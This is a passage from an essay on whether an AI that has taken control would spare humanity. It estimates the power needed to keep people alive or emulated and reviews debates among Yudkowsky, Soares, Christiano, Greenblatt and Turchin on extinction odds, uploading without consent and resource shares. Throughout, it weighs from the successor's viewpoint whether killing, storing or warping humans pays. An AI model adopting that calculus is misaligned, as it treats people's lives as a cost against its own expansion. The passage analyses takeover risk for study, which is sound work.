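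Superconducting circuits have come much closer to the limit. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites an 8-bit adder from 2019 that gave off 24 kT per junction, or switching device, about 35 times the Landauer limit at the circuit's temperature. Such circuits work only within a few degrees of absolute zero, so on Earth they need powerful refrigerators. A successor with large radiators in deep space might run them with much less refrigeration.

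### Slow lives and paused ones

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by emulations. The cost of running an emulation rises roughly in proportion to its speed. Retired emulations can therefore live cheaply by running slowly, while archived copies do not run at all.

If a successor slowed a 290-watt emulation a thousandfold, the computer would draw about 0.3 watts, and one year of the person's experience would take a thousand years. On today's GPUs, the same slowdown would reduce the power needed from 20 megawatts to 20 kilowatts, still almost twice what a living person needs in a habitat with vertical farms.

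Slowing an emulation on an ordinary computer lowers its power use but not the energy it needs for each year of experience. Comparing watts can therefore make emulations look arbitrarily efficient if we assume they run slowly enough. On a reversible computer, slowing down also saves energy, because slower steps cause less friction. Running a thousand times slower could cut the energy for each year of experience up to a thousandfold and the power up to a millionfold, until erasures or leaking current accounted for most of the remaining energy use.

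Counting storage, the power a slowed emulation draws is

power = speed × power in real time + power for storage

with speed as a fraction of real time. If the emulation's 1.2 petabytes sat on today's hard drives, the drives would draw about 320 watts at any speed. Slowing the 290-watt emulation a thousandfold would then save less than half of the total. A paused emulation stored in glass would draw nothing.

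### Waiting for a colder universe

A successor might store people now and run them when computing takes less energy, since a paused person does not experience the wait. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that advanced alien civilisations may be doing something similar, which would explain why we don't see them. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so it falls as the universe cools. The radiation left over from the Big Bang is now at about 3 kelvins, and its temperature falls exponentially as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it should drop below about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvins, the temperature of radiation that the expansion itself produces and that won't get any colder. By then a joule could erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it could in space today.

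Sandberg and colleagues argue that there would still be a reason to wait even with reversible computers, because every machine makes errors and correcting them means erasing bits. They don't expect anyone to wait for the lowest temperature, at which a system 50 million parsecs (about 160 million light-years) in radius would need 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from a single erased bit. A more practical time to start would be in about 270 billion years, when the background temperature falls to 10^-8 kelvins. Below that, quantum effects would cause more errors than heat does.

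Under the assumptions in the table, the simple 2025 design would need about 10^-8 watts per person at 10^-8 kelvins. Emulating everyone now alive would take about 77 watts, less than one living body uses. But to radiate 77 watts at that temperature, the computer would need as much surface area as a sphere about 11,000 light-years in radius. A smaller computer would have to run its emulations far more slowly.

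The successor would also need a lasting source of energy. The Sun has about five billion years left, and any sunlight the successor did not collect would be lost. Sandberg and colleagues consider this loss minor, because stars turn only about 0.07% of their mass into light, and they assume that an advanced civilisation could convert the rest to energy later. A successor without that ability would do better to collect sunlight while the Sun lasts.

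Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that waiting normally gains nothing. They argue that the resource a computer uses up is negentropy, the gap between a system's entropy and the most it could have. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of data at any temperature. The 10^30 figure assumes that a computer can shed entropy only by sending heat into the background radiation. But the universe is full of objects at different temperatures. An ideal engine running between two of them could power the erasures and put the entropy into the colder one. It could do this today without reducing the number of bits anyone could erase later.

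They accept that waiting would benefit a civilisation, but only after it had gained enough control over all the matter it could reach to stop any of it wasting negentropy, and had then used that matter up until everything was at the same temperature. Even then, it could delay the need to wait by enclosing some of the background radiation in a container and using it as another cold object.

The reply is convincing about what physics allows, but it assumes a very careful civilisation. Bennett and colleagues say that a civilisation that dumps its heat into the background too early "eats the seed corn", as an ordinary Dyson swarm would. The falling temperature of space gives a successor that wanted to keep people little reason to leave them in storage. It would do better to stop wasting heat, which would also save energy for everything else it did.

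### All of human history on one computer

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations, assuming 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second for each brain. He thinks simulating people's surroundings would add little, because the computer would need to fill in fine details only when somebody looked. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations a second, enough to simulate that history in a millionth of a second. Another version of the paper, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, credits the 10^42 figure to Bradbury.

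Bostrom's totals look about ten times too low. If 100 billion people have lived for an average of 50 years each, they have experienced about 1.6 × 10^20 seconds in total. Multiplying this by his figures for operations per second per brain gives between 1.6 × 10^34 and 1.6 × 10^37 operations. The difference hardly affects his conclusion, since the computer would still need at most 16 millionths of a second. At 2.9 × 10^-17 joules per operation, the higher total would take about 4.5 × 10^20 joules, or nine months of humanity's present energy supply.

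At the same energy per operation, the planet-sized computer would draw 2.9 × 10^25 watts, or 7.5% of the Sun's output. A solid ball the size of Jupiter would need a surface temperature of about 9,500 kelvins to radiate that much power, which is hotter than the surface of the Sun. The successor would have to spread the computer over a much larger area or make its operations mostly reversible. Bostrom also mentions Eric Drexler's design for a computer the size of a sugar cube that performs 10^21 instructions a second. If each instruction counts as one operation, the cube would give off 29 kilowatts, and Bostrom notes that its size does not include cooling or a power supply.

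If such a computer could be kept cool, Bostrom's argument would survive much more demanding emulations than he had in mind:

| FLOP/s per person | Time to run all human history | Share of the computer needed for eight billion people in real time |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.6 thousandths of a second | 1 part in 12 trillion |
| 10^22 | 1.6 seconds | 1 part in 12 billion |
| 10^25 | 26 minutes | 1 part in 12 million |
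| 10^30 | 5 years | 1 part in 125 |

The middle column applies only if the computer can run many lives at once and much faster than real time. Later generations would also have to wait for earlier ones to finish. A simulation of history would not bring back the specific people who lived, because nearly all of them died without leaving a brain to scan.

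## Whether a successor would spend even a small share

A successor with a finished Dyson swarm could keep all eight billion people alive in sealed habitats on about one part in 5 trillion of the Sun's output. The negligible-share argument is that such a small fraction is a reason to expect humanity to survive. People use this name for two different arguments.

In the indifference version, the successor need not care about people at all:

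1. Keeping humanity would take a negligible share of the successor's resources.
2. A powerful agent does not bother about negligible shares.
3. The successor would therefore leave humanity alone.

The slight-concern version adds a claim about what the successor wants:

1. Keeping humanity would take a negligible share of the successor's resources.
2. The successor would care about people at least slightly.
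3. Slight concern is enough to pay a negligible cost.
4. The successor would therefore keep humanity.

Both versions start from the same premise, which is true if the successor has a swarm but not if it has only today's power stations.

### Cheap things still need a reason

Yudkowsky argues against the indifference version in MIRI's essay on sunlight. The luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote, and $77.18 is the same fraction of that fortune as the Earth's share of the Sun's light. Arnault would not send $77 to a stranger who asked for it. He could easily afford to, but Yudkowsky says the outcome depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Even if Arnault gave out $77 at random, he would run out of money after 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more than 2.2 billion things he could spend it on.

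Yudkowsky adds that a successor that wanted to keep people alive would not need a large Solar System to do it. Even sealed habitats with today's less efficient vertical farms would use only 1/2,000 of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

Yudkowsky and Soares give two more examples in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*. Keeping a pile of forty-one stones in the house would cost almost nothing, but hardly anyone does it. Most people also don't put out sugar for the nearest anthill.

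A better defence of the indifference version is that taking things from people would be difficult and bring little benefit. A commenter on MIRI's essay argues that people would fight back, that other AIs would distrust an AI that preyed on weaker agents, and that human bodies contain nothing it couldn't get elsewhere. An indifferent successor might then find killing people more trouble than it was worth. But much of the danger comes from industry, which could overheat the planet even if the successor never attacked anyone. The successor would save time and factory sites by ignoring people, and those are worth much more to it than the atoms in human bodies.

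### Trading for sunlight

People might hope to pay for their sunlight with work. By David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
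| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs.

The law of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, rather than with taking the other country's land, and it assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the cost of feeding them. Similarly, a successor would gain more by trading with people than by taking their resources only if people could use those resources to make more of what it wanted than it could make with them itself.

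Judging by the power figures, humans could not support themselves by selling work that machines can also do. The power that keeps one person alive in a habitat with vertical farms would run ten of today's AI chips, each of which might match a person's abilities if Carlsmith is right. Computers near the Landauer limit would match about 370,000 people on the same power. Humans would have to sell something no machine could supply, such as their status as the original humans, and only a buyer who already cared about originals would pay for that.

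### Arnault's donations

A commenter on MIRI's essay points out that Arnault has given eight-figure sums to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another puts his total giving at about $100 million, which is 0.06% of his $170 billion and more than a million times $77. Others note that humanity needs only one Earth, and that Arnault might well pay $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species.

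Yudkowsky answers that the analogy was meant to show only that a powerful mind won't give up even a small part of its wealth for a goal it doesn't have, not that Arnault does no good. Another commenter recalls that an earlier draft used Bill Gates and addressed his philanthropy by noting that he gives a lot, but to causes he has chosen, so a stranger should not expect a cheque.

Humanity may not resemble that stranger, since people built the first AIs, already exist, and would be asking to keep something they have. One commenter replies with an imagined speech in which a future model, GPT-100, asks why humans deserve an Earth more than GPT-99, GPT-98 and all the other models in between. I don't expect the number of other claimants to settle the matter, since an AI might care about its makers in particular. But that reply relies on a claim about the AI's values, which the indifference version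 was supposed to avoid.

### Christiano's case for slight concern

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the best-known defence of the slight-concern version in online exchanges with Soares in 2023. He estimated that killing people would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. He expected most of that gain to come from faster development, because the AI would not have to keep the Earth habitable.

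He then asked how much kindness it would take to give up so little. By kindness he meant caring about what existing weak agents want. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and people already spend far more on protecting the environment or honouring gods that many of them doubt exist. Christiano thinks humanity devotes well over a millionth of its resources to the wishes of weaker creatures. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, so he wants a reason to expect AIs to be a million times less kind.

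He also argues that human preferences are a jumble of many parts, and that if an AI's preferences are too, there are many chances for at least a trillionth of them to be kind. Training would put almost no pressure on an AI to lose a preference that small. Companies also train AIs to imitate people, who are often kind, and to behave kindly.

Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. The main causes he feared were wars between AIs, weak AIs that killed people to win, and AIs with other plans for the Earth.

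According to a commenter on MIRI's essay, Carl Shulman, another researcher who has written on AI takeover, agreed with Christiano "approximately in full". Shulman also addressed the worry that living people might build a rival AI. He argued that the successor could assign several superintelligent guards to every human without greatly increasing the resources needed to keep people alive. The earlier figures support this. A guard that needed a thousand times the computing power Carlsmith estimated for a human brain would draw about 29 watts on a computer near the Landauer limit.

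### Soares's reply

Soares accepts that existing people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on giving them what they want, in precisely the right way. He doubts that slight kindness would take that form. An AI might grant wishes without safeguards and let people ruin themselves, or fulfil a baby's wishes without ever letting the baby grow up.

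He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He writes that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help fish become creatures that understood friendship. An agent can care about something and still spend nothing on it, however little it costs, because there is always a slightly different project that the agent prefers.

Christiano replied that someone who is trying to help other creatures and finds that they hate the help would normally try something else. An AI doesn't need a complete theory of human welfare to notice that people would rather not die.

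By the end, Soares and Christiano disagreed less than their main positions suggest. Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people and warp them rather than kill them. Christiano accepted that people might survive only as stored brains if an AI spent a trillionth of the available resources on them, but thought that with a billionth they would not have to die at all.

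In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares develop the objection by distinguishing an AI that has all of humanity's values at a low weight from one that has picked up only a few of them. Only the first would spend its small budget as people would want. Humans who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise change them to suit its other preferences. Or it might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous.

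This is a good reason to doubt that slight concern for humans would give them good lives, but a weaker reason to expect extinction, since people survive in some form in several of the examples.

### Greenblatt's odds

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt initially guessed that in about 85% of takeovers, the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. The motive could come from the AIs' own values or from trade with aliens or with agents the AIs could never contact. In the latter case, called acausal trade, each side acts on a prediction of what the other would do.

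He put the chance that a small motive would fail to save people at about 20%, because the AIs might be impatient, be racing one another, or never get round to such a small aim. Christiano considered conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. People and organisations rarely act on very small priorities that differ from the rest of their work, but Greenblatt thinks AIs might do better because they would be planning a huge industrial expansion anyway.

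Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a roughly 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. Greenblatt also gave a 30% chance that the AI would have a much larger motive and spend more than a thousandth of its resources on it. He put the chance of extinction through industrial expansion at 15%. He added about 4% for AIs that actively want people dead or changed beyond recognition, and 5% for the takeover itself. In total, he estimated about a 25% chance of extinction, with around half of all people dying on average.

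Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic. In a comment, he gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on people. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide the incentive, if the AIs cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If those conditions held and the two motives were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, almost the same as before. But he says they are correlated, because both depend on how common kindness is among powerful minds. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%.

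All these figures are guesses, as he says, but they still show how little of his estimate depends on the price of food or computing. Halving the power needed per person would change none of the figures.

### Testing his ranking

Greenblatt's ranking puts an untouched Earth at under a billionth of the successor's eventual resources, living people below that, and emulations at perhaps a trillionth. Measured by power, the order holds only for very efficient emulations:

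| How the successor keeps one person | Electricity used or given up |
|---|---|
| Emulation on today's GPUs | 20 MW |
| Untouched Earth (21 MW of sunlight) | 7 MW |
| Emulation on the best chips of today's kind | 100 kW |
| Sealed habitat | 1–10.5 kW |
| Emulation near the Landauer limit | 290 W |

All three emulations use simple neurons. The step from a billionth to a trillionth implies that an emulation would take a thousandth of the power given up for an untouched Earth, or about 7 kilowatts. GPUs would need nearly 3,000 times that much, and today's kind of chip would need 14 times as much even at its estimated efficiency ceiling. If the emulation included detailed ion channels, even a computer at the Landauer limit would use too much power, unless it erased fewer bits.

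But Greenblatt's shares mostly measure delay, so power per person is only part of the test. A year's delay puts about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe out of reach, so a trillionth corresponds to a delay of less than two days. Scanning everyone's brain in that time is hopeless with anything like today's microscopes. Preserving the brains first and scanning them later would need 1.5 billion machines, each taking nine hours per brain. Only the capacity diverted to building those machines would count as delay, since the successor's other industry could keep growing, but a trillionth still looks optimistic.

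Greenblatt says a successor would have to round people up whether it meant to shelter them or scan them, and that the delay would be comparable either way. He thinks it could then give humanity a whole star with negligible loss to itself. If he is right, a patient successor would gain little by choosing emulations over living people.

### A billionth may be several galaxies

A billionth of the reachable universe is about 4 to 20 galaxies. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on humanity's likely future under AI rule, uses a figure of about 4 billion reachable galaxies, and Ord's figure is about 20 billion. Even a trillionth of Ord's total contains around 2 billion stars.

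A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compares this to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. On this view, a successor that cared slightly about people would spend nothing on them if the same resources would do slightly more good elsewhere.

The disagreement is about the shape of the successor's preferences. Let R be its total resources, c the cost of keeping people, and w the value it puts on having them. If its other goals are linear, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much, it keeps people only when

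w > c

The total R does not appear, so becoming richer makes no difference. If a month's delay loses the successor a quarter of a galaxy, living people have to be worth more to it than that, whether it owns one galaxy or 20 billion.

Suppose instead that its other goals have diminishing returns, so that their value grows with the logarithm of R. Giving up c then loses ln R − ln(R − c), which is very nearly c/R when c is small. The successor keeps people when

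w > c/R

Now the fraction is what matters, and w can be tiny.

Preferences without diminishing returns can have the same effect. An agent might set aside a fixed share of whatever it has for each of its concerns, as some people give a tenth of their income to charity. Or it might follow a rule against killing existing creatures to take their things, unless following the rule would cost it a large part of its wealth. Greenblatt says he has something like this in mind rather than diminishing returns. He points out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep humans.

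His critics think such habits are human and unlikely to survive in a very capable mind. One calls it "bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to be so insensitive to scale. Another suggests that an AI could want to give a small share to everything it cares about, but care about so many things that it runs out of resources before reaching humanity.

A linear successor may have a selfish reason to consider the fraction c/R too. Keeping people might lower its chance of losing everything, for instance because more powerful beings might be testing it in a simulation, or because aliens might punish an AI that had killed its makers. If keeping people lowers that chance by p, it is worth p × R, so the successor should do it whenever p is greater than c/R. Turchin estimates p at 2%, by giving the simulation and the aliens a 10% chance each and assuming a one-in-ten chance in either case that sparing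 humanity makes a difference. If c/R is one billionth, that estimate of p is 20 million times larger than it needs to be.

The argument is weaker than it looks because p has to be a net figure. Some powerful beings might prefer humans in storage, or want something quite different done with them. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compares the argument to a Pascal's wager with many gods. Nobody knows how these possibilities balance, but the threshold is so low that they would have to cancel almost exactly for the insurance to be worthless.

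Another commenter's estimate of the computation given up to keep a person alive is far too high unless computers are almost perfectly reversible. The commenter assumes that matter can perform 10^35 operations per second per kilogram and that a person needs about 8 tonnes of it. Each second of human life would then displace nearly 10^39 operations, which the commenter equates to 3 billion years of work by every computer now in existence. But a computer that erases 10,000 bits per operation at 300 kelvins would need 2.9 × 10^22 watts to run at 10^39 operations a second, or about 1/13,000 of the Sun's output. If power is the limit, a person's 10.5 kilowatts would support less than 4 × 10^20 operations a second, over a billion billion times fewer.

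### The share at each stage

Turchin divides the successor's growth into stages. He thinks killing humans would be very useful to it during the takeover and still useful while it was building a Dyson swarm. Once the swarm was finished, the gain would fall to about 10^-12 of its resources, and to something like 10^-35 for a galaxy-sized AI. The table provides a check on this trend, using 84 terawatts for people in habitats with vertical farms and 1.7 × 10^17 watts for the Earth's sunlight.

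| Stage | Power available | Share for people in habitats | Share for the Earth's sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after taking control | 2 × 10^13 W | 420% | it cannot yet collect this light |
| Industry near the Earth's heat limit | 10^16 W | 0.8% | it cannot yet collect most of this light |
| Finished swarm | 3.8 × 10^26 W | 2 × 10^-13 | 4.5 × 10^-10 |
| Every star in the Milky Way | 4 × 10^37 W | 2 × 10^-24 | 4 × 10^-21 |
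| All reachable galaxies | 4 × 10^46 W | 2 × 10^-33 | 4 × 10^-30 |

Turchin's trend is right, but he sets the later shares too low. The gap that lets sunlight through to the Earth takes a share several hundred times larger than 10^-12, and 10^-35 is close to the share of all the reachable galaxies that human bodies alone would take.

Keeping humans alive would take a smaller share of a successor's power as that power grew, but humans would first have to survive the stages when the share was larger. An AI that had just taken control could keep everyone alive by leaving them on their farms. This would become harder once its industry began to damage the climate. Habitats for everyone would take 1% of its power once that power reached 8.4 × 10^15 watts, about nine doublings from today. If all of that industry were on the ground, its heat would already have warmed the Earth by about 5 kelvins.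 The successor would have to start building shelters or move its factories into space before then, while the share was still above 1%.

Greenblatt thinks this is manageable. The AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, pause briefly to move people in, and then resume expanding. He guesses that growing mostly in space, to spare the whole Earth, would delay the AI by less than three years and probably less than one.

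In a 2026 reply in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin argues that humans would fight back, so they are unlikely to die passively as a side effect of industrial growth unless they lost all power almost instantly. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, and considers outcomes in between less likely than Greenblatt does. If he is right, the resources needed to keep people alive matter less than those needed to defeat them. An AI that people could still threaten might kill them even though it could easily feed them.

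A small share can also become harder to defend later, when nobody is short of power. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* starts from optimistic assumptions, including fairly kind AIs and an agreement to protect the Earth and its sunlight. Its author still expects most biological humans to die out within 10 to 80 years, or to be uploaded with doubtful consent. Once AIs have claimed all the spare matter in the Solar System, the AI lineages that take the most resources will tend to outgrow the others, and their descendants may not feel bound by the agreement.

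Upkeep for humans lasts only as long as somebody keeps agreeing to provide it. As an invented example, suppose the AIs redesign themselves a thousand times, and each redesign has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dropping the commitment to humans. The commitment then has only a 37% chance of surviving all the redesigns. The author accepts that powerful AIs could prevent this by agreeing to a permanent safeguard, but they would have to do so while most of them still cared about humans.

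### What slight concern would buy

A successor that wanted to preserve humanity with as little energy as possible would start by storing brains or genomes rather than by leaving Earth untouched. Preserving one person's brain and storing it for a thousand years takes about 1.6 × 10^8 joules. Keeping the same person in a habitat with vertical farms for that long takes 2 million times as much. Writing a genome in glass takes 62 joules.

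*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a hopeful account of how AIs would treat any humans they kept. It argues that factory-farmed animals suffer because people want something from them, whereas mature AIs would have no use for humans and so no reason to mistreat them. But in the discussion below the essay, its author accepts that a stingy AI might digitise everyone and rebuild them when convenient. It could even skip the scans and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. That would kill everyone now alive but still satisfy an AI that cared only that humanity had a future.

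Some kinds of concern for humans would take even less to satisfy. One of Greenblatt's commenters points out that a plush toy can satisfy the wish for a pet. Similarly, a successor that merely liked having humans around might be content with language models trained on people's diaries.

Greenblatt counts uploading someone without their consent as death if they would object to it on reflection, including because they strongly disliked what happened to them afterwards. He does not count uploads that people agree to, or would accept after thinking it over, as deaths. He agrees that a paused emulation is dead if nobody ever restarts it, but he thinks running one takes so few resources that any motive would be enough to restart it.

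His definition leaves several questions open. One commenter imagines an AI that offers people a choice between dying, living in a bare shelter, and being uploaded to a far richer life. Most might choose the upload, but it is hard to call that free consent. Another suspects that many religious people would fear being uploaded and traded to aliens more than an ordinary death. Agreeing to the scan also wouldn't settle how people lived afterwards. In one example in If Anyone Builds It, an AI puts everyone's digitised brain into a simulated world and leaves them alone, and the first person to master the system becomes a permanent dictator.

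Greenblatt replies that keeping people physically alive takes so few extra resources that an AI which cared about their wishes would probably do it. That follows if the AI does care and judges the resources as a share of everything it has. Other motives favour keeping people as stored copies. A commenter notes that an AI keeping humans to trade would get more offers for stored minds, because some buyers would want to study people and others to free them. It could build them bodies and a planet later if a buyer asked.
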